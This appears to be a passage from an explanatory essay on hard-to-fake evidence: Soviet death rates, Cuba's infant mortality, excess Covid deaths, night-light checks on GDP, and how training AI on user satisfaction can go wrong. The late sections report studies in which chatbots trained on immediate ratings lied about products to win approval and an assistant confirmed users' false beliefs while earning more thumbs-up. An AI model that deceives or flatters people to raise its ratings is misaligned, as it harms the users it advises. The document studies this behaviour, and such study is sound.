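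The evidence on adults is much stronger. Between 1959 and 1979, the death rate among Russian men aged 40 to 44 rose by nearly 50%. In Moscow it rose by more than 60%. Better registration is a poor explanation, because some of the largest increases were in industrial regions that already had good records. It would also probably have raised the recorded death rates of women, which fell at most ages. Anderson and Silver, who had done the most to cast doubt on the infant figures, accept that the increase in deaths among Russian men was real. The main causes were heart disease and injuries, and heavy drinking contributed to many of both.

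Figures for deaths among old people are less trustworthy. *The Changing Shape of Soviet Mortality, 1958-1985*, by the same two researchers, finds the official death rates above age 60 implausibly low, and suggests that the reported increases at those ages may mostly reflect better data. Soviet statisticians evidently doubted the recorded rates too. In their life tables, which turn death rates into life expectancy, they replaced those rates with a formula above age 90 in 1958–59, above 70 in 1968–71 and above 63 in 1984–85. Each change in method lowered the calculated life expectancy, even with no rise in actual death rates. So a researcher looking for decline would have done better to track deaths among middle-aged men than deaths among infants or pensioners, or life expectancy at birth.

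Western estimates had Soviet output per person growing by 2.1% a year in the 1970s and household consumption by 2.6%, while middle-aged men were dying at higher rates. The test is supposed to find this kind of gap. It could arise without anyone lying about the economy, since a country can produce more goods while its men die younger. The economist Amartya Sen has argued for judging economic success by mortality partly because output and mortality can diverge. The death rates also responded to events. When Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol in the mid-1980s, male mortality fell sharply, and PRB's *High Death Rate Among Russian Men Predates Soviet Union's Demise* (2000) describes how quickly the gains disappeared after the campaign collapsed.

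Brainerd found that the regional death counts almost always added up to the national totals in the archives, and that these totals agreed with the published ones. The central agency therefore doesn't seem to have kept true figures for itself while publishing invented ones, though it hid figures when they became embarrassing. Local officials may still have sent it false numbers.

### Cuba's stillbirths

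Cuba publishes its infant mortality rate every year, and for a long time the rate was low. In 2004 it was 5.79 per thousand, close to the European average, although Cuba was much poorer. Doctors are suspected of having recorded some newborns' deaths as stillbirths.

Suppose a hospital delivers 1,000 live babies, of whom 10 die in their first year, 6 of them in the first week. If doctors record 4 of those 6 early deaths as stillbirths, the hospital will report 6 infant deaths among 996 live births, and its infant death rate will fall from 10 per thousand to about 6.

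Recording four first-week deaths as stillbirths still satisfies the population equation, but it changes the ratio of stillbirths to first-week deaths. The hospital's true ratio was 9 to 6, or 1.5, while the reported ratio is 13 to 2, or 6.5. Late stillbirths and first-week deaths share many causes, such as infections and complications in labour, so countries with many of one usually have many of the other. A country with many late stillbirths but few first-week deaths would be very unusual.

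In *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) compared Cuba with European countries that had consistently recorded late fetal deaths (stillbirths after roughly 22 weeks of pregnancy) and deaths in the first week of life. In 2004, the ratio of late fetal deaths to first-week deaths ranged from 1.04 in Denmark to 3.03 in Spain, while Cuba's was about 6. Cuba reported fewer first-week deaths than Germany, but about twice as many late fetal deaths as the worst European country.

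They then estimated the true rate. They assumed that Cuba had reported the right total of late fetal and first-week deaths, and that only the division between the two was wrong. If PD is that total and r is the true ratio of late fetal deaths to first-week deaths, then:

> true first-week deaths = PD ÷ (1 + r)

Cuba reported about 15.1 late fetal and first-week deaths per 1,000 live births. If the ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths matched the European median of 1.8, first-week deaths would be 15.1 ÷ 2.8, or about 5.4 per 1,000, rather than the reported 2.13. Adding the difference to the official infant mortality rate raises it from 5.79 to about 9.0. A second method, which predicts the ratio from Cuba's health and economic conditions, gives 10.1. If the ratio were as high as Spain's, the rate would still be 29% above the official figure.

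There are other possible explanations for Cuba's high ratio. It is unlikely to be a single year's error, because it was above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012. Cuba has many abortions, and counting late ones as fetal deaths would raise the ratio, but its yearbook says it follows the WHO definitions, which exclude them. Some of the low infant mortality seems to be genuine. Cuban doctors screen for fetal abnormalities, and many parents end affected pregnancies. In 2015 malformations and chromosomal disorders killed 9.4 infants per 10,000 births in Cuba and 25.7 in Chile, where abortion was then illegal. But screening doesn't obviously explain why so few very small babies appear in Cuba's records. Babies weighing between 500 and 999 grams made up 0.42% of Chile's live births that year and 0.05% of Cuba's, as we would expect if Cuban doctors often recorded such babies as stillborn.

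Cuban doctors had infant mortality targets to meet, which is the likely motive for the reclassification and the one Econlib gives. Powell, Berdine and Geloso (2018) argue in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* that even the genuine part of Cuba's success owes more to repression than to good health care.

The corrected rate is worse than that of every European country in the comparison, but it is close to Costa Rica's and slightly better than the average for countries at Cuba's level of development. So the manipulation probably made a good result look astonishing. It also didn't stop the official rate from rising when conditions got worse. OnCuba News' *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba* gives an official rate of 4.0 in 2017 and 2018, and 7.6 by 2021. If doctors relabel about the same share of deaths each year, the trend will still be visible.

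### Counting the pandemic's dead

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments announced daily death counts that depended heavily on who got tested and what a doctor wrote on the death certificate. Demographers avoided this problem by counting deaths from all causes and subtracting the number they would have expected without a pandemic. The difference, called excess deaths, can be calculated without anyone knowing or admitting what a particular person died of.

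The difficulty is choosing the expected number. Suppose a country had 95,000 deaths in 2015 and 1,000 more each year after that, reaching 99,000 in 2019. In 2020 it has 112,000, of which it attributes 5,000 to Covid. Continuing the trend gives an expected 100,000 deaths and an excess of 12,000. Using the five-year average gives an expected 97,000 and an excess of 15,000. Both estimates are far above the official 5,000, but the second is a quarter larger than the first.

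In May 2022 the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a likely range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported about 5.4 million Covid deaths. Much of the difference had innocent causes, such as a shortage of tests in many countries and deaths from other illnesses that overwhelmed hospitals couldn't treat. Where countries lacked usable death registers, the WHO had to estimate deaths with a statistical model. India, for example, had reported about 480,000 Covid deaths, and its government rejected the method the WHO used to estimate 4.7 million excess deaths there.

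Estimates of excess deaths were disputed even where death registers were good. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, then cut this to 122,000 after critics pointed out that its curve for expected deaths had bent downwards for no good reason. Another large study estimated about 18 million excess deaths worldwide.

Russia is the most useful case for judging political pressure because its government published both a coronavirus death count and total deaths from all causes. By the end of 2021, its coronavirus task force had announced about 310,000 deaths, while the state statistics agency's monthly totals implied roughly a million excess deaths. Anyone with a spreadsheet could find the discrepancy within months. Neighbouring Belarus prevented such a comparison by not publishing its monthly deaths after June 2020.

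### Which attacks worked

| Case | What officials did | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| USSR, 1937 | Suppressed a census and padded the next | Archives | About 50 years |
| China, 1959–61 | Inflated harvests and withheld population data | Censuses and birth histories | Over 20 years |
| USSR, 1970s | Stopped publishing | Scattered Soviet publications, then official release | About 5 years, then 11 |
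| Cuba | Probably recorded newborn deaths as stillbirths | Ratio to first-week deaths | Nearly 20 years |
| Covid-19, Russia | Attributed few deaths to Covid | Deaths from all causes | Months |

Withholding figures was the most effective method and also the easiest, since a government that publishes nothing has no false figures to keep consistent. But if the figures used to appear regularly, their absence can itself be evidence of trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that governments stop publishing a death rate in 50% of cases when it is getting worse and in 5% when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so an unexplained end to publication would be stronger evidence of trouble than most statistics. It wouldn't show how bad the trouble is or whom it affects.

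Reclassification lasted a long time in Cuba because every death stayed in the records, under a heading that few people checked. As with the Chicago homicide, reclassification can distort counts of narrow categories, such as infant deaths or Covid deaths, but it hardly affects the count of deaths from all causes. Delay hides deaths only for a while, because those held over from December raise the next year's figure.

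Governments rarely invented figures that were consistent across all their records. The 1939 census is the closest example, and even there the government added only a percent or two to the count after arresting the people who had counted honestly. The table would not include a forgery that agreed with every other record, because nobody would have found it. The best evidence that such forgeries are uncommon comes from the Soviet archives, where researchers could compare the death figures a secretive government had published with its internal records.

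## Are energy, light and capital figures harder to fake than reported output?

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's economic output, is the total value of the goods and services the country produces in a year. Statisticians can't count it directly, as census takers count people, so they estimate it from surveys, tax records, company accounts and many assumptions. Missing children or extra graves can later expose false population or death figures, but an exaggerated GDP figure leaves no such evidence. Night-time light can provide a separate check, because growing towns get brighter and satellites can record the light without the government's permission.

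### Comparing growth with light

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used satellite measurements of light at night to look for exaggerated GDP figures. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Its data for each country and year included reported GDP, average brightness at night and a political freedom score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries. American military weather satellites measured the brightness, so almost none of the governments reporting GDP had any control over the measurements.

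In its simplest form, the test estimates this equation:

> log GDP = a × log light + b × autocracy + c × (autocracy × log light) + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as size. The year effect removes anything that affects every country at once, such as a world recession or a new satellite. The elasticity a is the percentage growth in reported GDP that goes with 1% more light in a free country, and c is how much larger that elasticity is in an autocracy. If light and output were related in the same way everywhere, and all governments reported honestly, c would be zero.

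If 10% more light goes with 3% more GDP in democracies, an autocracy whose light grows by 10% should also report growth of about 3%. If autocracies typically report 4%, the extra point needs an explanation. Martinez found that reported GDP does rise more in autocracies than in democracies for the same increase in light. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Over twenty years, an economy that had grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

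The extra growth could be real if autocracies grow through industries that produce little light at night, or connect fewer new homes to the grid. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez found that differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices didn't account for the result. He also found that the discrepancy was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election, when governments have more reason to exaggerate.

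He ran another test using foreign aid. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, reserves its grants and cheap loans for countries below a certain income, so a country just under the limit has a reason not to look richer. Among countries that started out eligible, the discrepancy appeared only after they passed the limit and lost access to further aid.

The discrepancy appeared only in investment and government spending, where the figures depend on what the government says it spent. It didn't appear in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which researchers can check against household surveys. We would expect this pattern if independent records make lying harder.

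There is no obvious reason why an industry would produce little light mainly before elections, or start doing so when a country loses its aid, so these results are better evidence of manipulation than the 35% figure. But they could still have an innocent explanation. Governments often spend more before elections, and hiring thousands of clerks raises GDP without making a town much brighter.

### How much exaggeration?

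The size of the estimate depends on the data and the method. The earlier draft, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, found that the most autocratic governments inflated growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, compared with about 1.35 in the published version. Both estimates measure exaggeration relative to democracies, so they are too low if democracies also exaggerate.

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, argue that some democracies overstate their GDP. They also object to using one elasticity between light and output for many countries, because latitude, access to electricity and habits of using light at night all affect how much light a country emits at a given level of output. They used a separate elasticity for each of 132 countries and counted only the remaining discrepancies as possible manipulation. Their estimates of manipulation were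 much lower than those in Martinez's draft. In democracies, a 1% overstatement preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people who intended to vote for the government.

This method can miss exaggeration that stays at the same rate. If a government adds a third to its growth every year, its GDP always rises by a third more than its light would suggest, and the exaggeration becomes part of the country's own elasticity. The cautious estimates may therefore be too low, and the original ones too high. The result on voters could also have another explanation, since citizens would have good reason to like their government more if the economy really grew in ways that don't show at night.

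The satellites also measured very bright and very dim places poorly. In the World Bank's *Shedding light on night lights data*, the economist John Gibson explains that they recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 63, and that 82% of Jakarta reached the maximum, so its brightly lit port was indistinguishable from the surrounding city. In a study of Africa, the satellites recorded no light in about half of the areas with between 10,000 and 100,000 inhabitants. Researchers tested the sensors by pointing a bank of 1,000-watt warehouse lamps at the sky in the American wilderness, and the satellites detected them on only half the nights.

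These faults matter especially here because Martinez's analysis depends on changes over time. *Three Facts About Night Lights Data* (Gibson and Boe-Gibson, 2020) found that light predicts differences in output between places far better than it predicts year-to-year changes. Light also predicts farming output less well than manufacturing output.

Noise in the light data could produce Martinez's main result without anybody lying, because random error in a measure weakens its apparent relation to everything else. Suppose 1% more light really goes with 0.4% more output in every country. If half the variation in measured light in democracies is noise, the estimate for them falls to 0.2%. If only a third is noise in autocracies, perhaps because their light is growing faster, the estimate for them falls to 0.27%. Autocracies would then appear to overstate growth by a third even though no government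 had falsified its figures. But noise would not easily explain why the discrepancy depends on aid rules, or why it is missing from exports.

Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) have built a night-light series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for the brightness limit, light that spills into neighbouring areas and changes of satellite. In poor countries it predicts local development better than the raw series, especially over time. Repeating Martinez's test on it would show how much of his result came from the old satellites.

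Even with good satellite images, no single formula converts light into economic output everywhere. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) used newer images of Brazil, Italy, the United States, Indonesia and Kenya. When the areas compared were small, 1% more light went with about 1% more output or income in Italy and the United States, and roughly so in Brazil. Errors grew in dim places, and a formula fitted to areas of one size needed adjusting before it worked for another. But Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, note that many researchers calculate growth in one place using an estimate from somewhere else of how output changes with light.

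Light data therefore give good reason to doubt a country's growth figures but are a poor substitute for them. The draft's correction reduces China's growth between 1992 and 2008 from a reported factor of about 3.3 to about 2.5. Martinez acknowledges that other studies of China find no evidence of manipulation, or even that the government understated growth.

### What happened when officials watched the meter

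In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of China's Liaoning province, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable. He relied instead on electricity consumption, the volume of rail cargo and the amount of bank lending, according to a leaked diplomatic cable quoted by Marketplace (2010). He trusted the cargo figures because the railway charged by weight, and the lending figures because banks charged interest. AFP's *Top Chinese official says some economic data man made* (2010) reports that he called all other figures, especially GDP, "for reference only".

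Li reasoned that people rarely record cargo or loans that don't exist if somebody then has to pay for them. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, objected that his figures gave too much weight to industry. A steelworks uses far more electricity and rail freight than a software company with the same sales, so a country that moves from steel to software can keep growing while Li's figures stay flat.

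The Economist combined Li's three figures into a "Li Keqiang index", as Fortune's *The ABCs of PRC GDP* (2018) recounts, and analysts began to use it as a check on Chinese growth. Li became premier in 2013.

Seven years later, local governments had to show Beijing that businesses were reopening after the first wave of Covid-19. Many used electricity consumption as the proxy (Yuan and Li, 2020, *Chinese Firms Are Leaving Lights and Equipment Running to Boost Recovery Figures*). Hangzhou wanted companies to reach 75% of their 8 January consumption by the end of February, and 90% by 10 March. A civil servant quoted in Caixin Global's *Lights Are On but No One's Working* (2020) estimated that only 40% of one industrial park had really restarted. A district official said many companies would rather waste a little money on power, which the government was subsidising, than irritate local officials.

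Ma (2020) reported in *Some local manufacturers in Zhejiang asked to falsify work resumption* that the city of Wenzhou told its local regulators to correct their policies after a plant there turned out to be running its machines idle.

The electricity readings in these cases were accurate, so this was gaming rather than misreporting, much as Campbell's law would predict. Satellite measurements of light would have been misleading too, because some of the companies left their lights on.

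Even so, the inflated figures didn't hide the shutdown. Zhejiang, the province that contains both cities, used 21.3% less electricity in the first two months of 2020 than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China's Electricity Consumption Drops by Most in Five Years* (2020). Much of that fall probably came before the targets took effect, so it doesn't show how badly gaming distorted the recovery. To measure that, an investigator could compare electricity use with something the idle machines didn't affect, such as lorry traffic. A factory that is producing receives parts and ships goods, so high electricity use with few lorries would be suspicious. Comparisons like this make Li's three figures harder to game together than any one of them alone.

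### Capital that nobody counts

Physical capital sounds as solid as electricity, but the published figure for a country's capital stock usually comes from a calculation:

> this year's capital = last year's capital − depreciation + new investment

The perpetual inventory method estimates a country's capital by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation, the loss of value through wear and ageing. Companies and governments report the investment, and statisticians adjust it for prices and assume a rate of depreciation.

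Exaggerated investment therefore adds capital that doesn't exist to the calculated stock. Suppose a country invests 10 units a year and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital will eventually settle at 200 units, where annual wear equals new investment. If officials report investment of 12 units a year, the calculated stock will settle at 240. Investment was one of the two parts of GDP in which Martinez found signs of exaggeration, so in an autocracy the capital stock may be less trustworthy than GDP as a whole.

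An honest mistake about depreciation can distort capital figures as much as a lie. Suppose a company buys $90 billion of computer chips every year. If its accountant assumes that chips lose their value evenly over three years, the company values its chips at 90 + 60 + 30 = $180 billion just after a purchase. If the accountant assumes six years, the same purchases are valued at $315 billion.

A direct count avoids some of this. Analysts can photograph power stations and measure warehouse floor space by satellite, and they can compare a chip manufacturer's sales with its customers' purchases. But an empty tower adds as much to a count of buildings as a full one. The most informative evidence combines a count of equipment with a measure of its use, such as the electricity it consumes.

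### How large is the AI economy?

AI suits this kind of measurement because it runs in data centres, large buildings full of chips that use a great deal of power. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of global electricity use. That figure covers all computing, not just AI. Although electricity use is hard to fake, the estimate comes largely from modelling because many operators don't publish their meter readings.

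Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, used electricity to estimate how much AI the United States produces. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, but did this research in his university role.) They calculated how many hours AI chips had run from projections of data centres' power use for AI, the power each type of chip draws and each type's share of the total. They then multiplied those hours by the price of renting each chip, which gave spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more for the same money.

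The electricity cost an estimated $2.3 billion in 2023, $5.9 billion in 2024 and $11.9 billion in 2025. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $11.9 billion would buy about 149 terawatt-hours, or between 3% and 4% of American electricity generation.

The projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures are based on a forecast rather than meter readings. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. They consider the two broadly consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage, but the growth rates differ. Spending grew by 145% in 2024 on the American estimate and by 291% on the worldwide one. In 2025 the rates were closer, at 142% and 166%. Both estimates support the claim that AI computing is growing very fast, but they differ too much to establish the rate.

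Korinek and McKelvey then treat AI as if it were a separate country that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. This imaginary country's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, its GDP grew by about 2,600% in each of 2024 and 2025. At 2023 prices, its 2025 output comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year.

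The adjustment tracks the output price of the cheapest AI model that reaches a given score on standard tests. That price fell by about 97% a year, but models also gave longer answers, which reduced the fall to 94%. By this measure, a company that spends the same amount as last year gets about sixteen times as much AI.

The sequence begins with electricity and chips and ends with test scores, which are much easier to game. AI companies compete on these tests, and a model's scores can improve more than its usefulness. Korinek and McKelvey accept that it is uncertain how test scores relate to economic value. Electricity and chip sales support the tripling of computing, but they can't confirm a 27-fold increase in output.

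Ordinary GDP shows little of this, mostly for accounting reasons. When a law firm buys an AI service, GDP counts the legal advice the firm sells but doesn't count the AI separately. AI spending is also scattered across many industries, and falling prices keep revenue down. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that improvements in AI would have added at most about 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if every improvement had passed straight into final goods. In a shorter companion paper, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they urge statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI.

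Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 459* that people who work in AI find it impossible to reconcile what the technology can do with an economy that stays normal. Their impression is a soft indicator, and they could be right about the future even if the economy hasn't changed yet.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* looks for that change in twelve American statistics. For each one, researchers fit a model to the years before 2020 and simulate what would have happened if the series had stayed near its 2010 level. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. In the update of 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

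Total energy consumption grew at close to its historical average rate. Electricity generation grew slightly faster than usual, which counted as mild evidence. This is roughly what Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply. If AI's electricity use doubled in 2025 to about 149 terawatt-hours, the increase would be less than 2% of national generation. But electric cars, new factories and hot summers also raise electricity use, so a small rise is weak evidence about AI.

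The two strong results were for capital's share of national income (the part that goes to owners rather than workers) and the share of software and research in the value of business assets. Both continued long upward trends. Because the lab compares them with their 2010 levels, a trend that began before modern AI can still count as strong evidence. The value of software and research also comes from official estimates of capital stocks, which depend on assumptions about depreciation.

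The economist William Nordhaus suggested the ratio of capital to output in 2021 as a sign of AI-driven growth, but the lab left it out because it could move either way. Even an accurate physical measure is useless as a test if nobody can say beforehand which way it should move. The ratio would rise if companies built data centres long before these produced much, but very productive machines would eventually lower it.

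Electricity, light and chip counts are most useful for testing claims about scale. If a government announced an AI boom while its data centres drew no more power than before, there would be good reason to disbelieve it. If power use did rise, the boom would probably be real, but power use would be the same whether the chips were designing medicines or writing fraudulent emails. Rising electricity output also doesn't show that people are living better. Soviet power stations generated about 75% more electricity in 1980 than in 1970, while the death rate among middle-aged Russian men rose over the same decade.

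## What happens to satisfaction ratings when AI systems are trained on them?

Nobody can rerun the Soviet 1970s to see what would have kept more men alive, but AI researchers can train two copies of a model on different ratings and compare how well each copy serves its users. It is hard to know how well those users did, because most conversations have no agreed right answer. One way around this is to invent a small world and decide the right answers in advance.

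### A shop with known right answers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated online shop where a chatbot advises customers. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the products' features but the customer can't, so the customer has to ask. The true utility of a visit is:

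- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement;
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product does meet it.

Suppose two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, and a third without it costs $1,010. The $1,438 set gives a utility of 1, the $1,860 set gives 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or about 0.77, and the $1,010 set gives −1. In one of the paper's sample conversations, with the same prices, the listing for the $1,010 television didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot told the customer the television had 8K, and the customer bought it.

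That chatbot was Llama-2-7B, a small language model, after training on immediate feedback. A larger model simulated the customers. Each simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store whose service it preferred, before learning whether the product was good. The training used 10,000 of these comparisons. To compare satisfaction with utility, Liang and colleagues converted customers' ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 to one of −1 to 1.

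During training, average satisfaction rose steadily to 0.97 while average utility fell to −0.71. A customer who buys something unsuitable scores −1 on utility and everyone else, including anyone who leaves without buying, scores at least 0, so at least 71% of customers bought the wrong thing. With a second training method, satisfaction ended at 0.95 and utility at −0.51. Satisfaction also rose and utility fell for simulated advisers on restaurants and online courses.

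This was gaming, since the simulated customers really were satisfied when they gave their ratings.

### Rating after the outcome

A customer who rates a shop's chatbot right after the conversation has to predict how good the television will be. The chatbot can raise the rating by finding a better television or by making the customer expect one, and it can create false expectations even when the shop has nothing suitable. If the customer instead gives the rating after finding out whether the television has 8K resolution, falsely claiming that it does no longer helps the chatbot's rating.

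Liang and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the chatbot on ratings from simulated customers who had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. This copy ended with a utility of 0.18 and a satisfaction of 0.41. The earlier copy had higher satisfaction even though it misled most of its customers, so a comparison based on satisfaction alone would have favored it.

The outcomes in this training were predictions by a language model. The method still worked when the small model being trained made the predictions, though utility was a little lower, at 0.12. These predictions were less accurate, but the chatbot's sales talk couldn't influence them, so lying in the conversation brought no reward.

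Hindsight only covers what happens before the customer gives the rating. The paper includes a limit on how far a comparison between two AI systems can be wrong if the rater sees only the first N steps of what follows:

> maximum error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the maximum error is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. Buyers notice a television's faults within days. Career advice may take years to go wrong, and someone who rates a doctor on the way out of the clinic doesn't yet know whether the treatment worked. The slow failures that Christiano describes would take even longer to appear.

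Customers also learned only about the product they had bought, so a chatbot could still deceive them about the others. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the more expensive machine and had no reason to complain, because it had the racks they wanted.

### Real shoppers

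Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online in the United States. Half used one trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome. Everyone rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers could then return it.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
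|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A survey straight after the conversation would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly among people who used the other one, as Goodhart's law would predict.

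This study trained the chatbots entirely with simulated raters and had real people test them. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of stores. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, though, and a majority vote hides disagreement. Real shoppers also read reviews and stop going to shops that cheat them, so a real chatbot of this kind would probably do less damage before somebody noticed.

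### Thumbs up for Claude

Outside a simulation, the true utility is unknown, so researchers have to look for signs of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Language models read and classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to look at private messages.

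The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

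Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations where the text showed that harm had actually happened, approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs,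 probably because many of those users said they regretted it. As in the shop, ratings fell when people could see that something had gone wrong.

Sharma and colleagues are cautious about the cause. A click applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who click may also differ from people who don't. For example, people seeking comfort might be more likely to click thumbs up than people with a broken computer program, although the pattern held within each subject area. The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started clicking.

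They also tested whether this kind of approval affects training. A preference model stands in for human raters during training, and they used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to score them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies changed the rate of disempowering ones little, so this preference model gave little protection against them, though it was less of a problem than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been.

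### Mood, attachment and health

Randomised trials are better at separating causes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a friendship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

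In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Friendlier versions also improved people's mood just after a conversation, by an average of about 2.5 points over the month, but this benefit shrank too. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being with standard questionnaires and found that the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference. For emotional health the 95% range ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny effect in either direction.

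But people who used friendlier versions were more attached to the AI. They were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Across the study, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one extra person showed this pattern. A company that judged the versions by first impressions would therefore choose a friendly one, and a company that judged them by how much people wanted the AI might do the same.

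But people didn't rate the friendlier versions as more helpful, and their helpfulness ratings stayed steady all month. "Was this helpful?" seems to have been a better question than "Did you like it?", at least when the model hadn't been trained to seem helpful.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested advice more directly in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice reported following it. In the control group, 60% also reported following some advice from their chat.

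By then the two groups' well-being did not differ. The paper's November 2025 abstract states that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* says the conversations temporarily raised it. Since the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A single conversation may also be too little to change anyone's life, whether the advice is good or bad.

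People don't seem to accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were poor. The paper also cites evidence that AI models give more flattering advice than people do, so people may find it easier to resist poor reasoning than flattery.

An app designed to improve well-being did better. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students an app called Flourish, in which a chatbot suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting a friend, and put the rest on a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging than those without it. When asked what the app was like, 58% of users mentioned better well-being without being prompted, so in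 this case users' opinions of the product agreed with the trial's results.

The effects were small, and many only just reached statistical significance. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change. The outcomes were all self-reported, and students on a waiting list know they are missing out, which can affect their answers. Two authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. The trial is some evidence that an AI product can be both popular and good for people, but it tested a chatbot that encourages users to see their friends, which is rather different from one designed to act as their friend.

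### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Self-reports about AI can be badly wrong even when people are describing their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers who worked on public software projects listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

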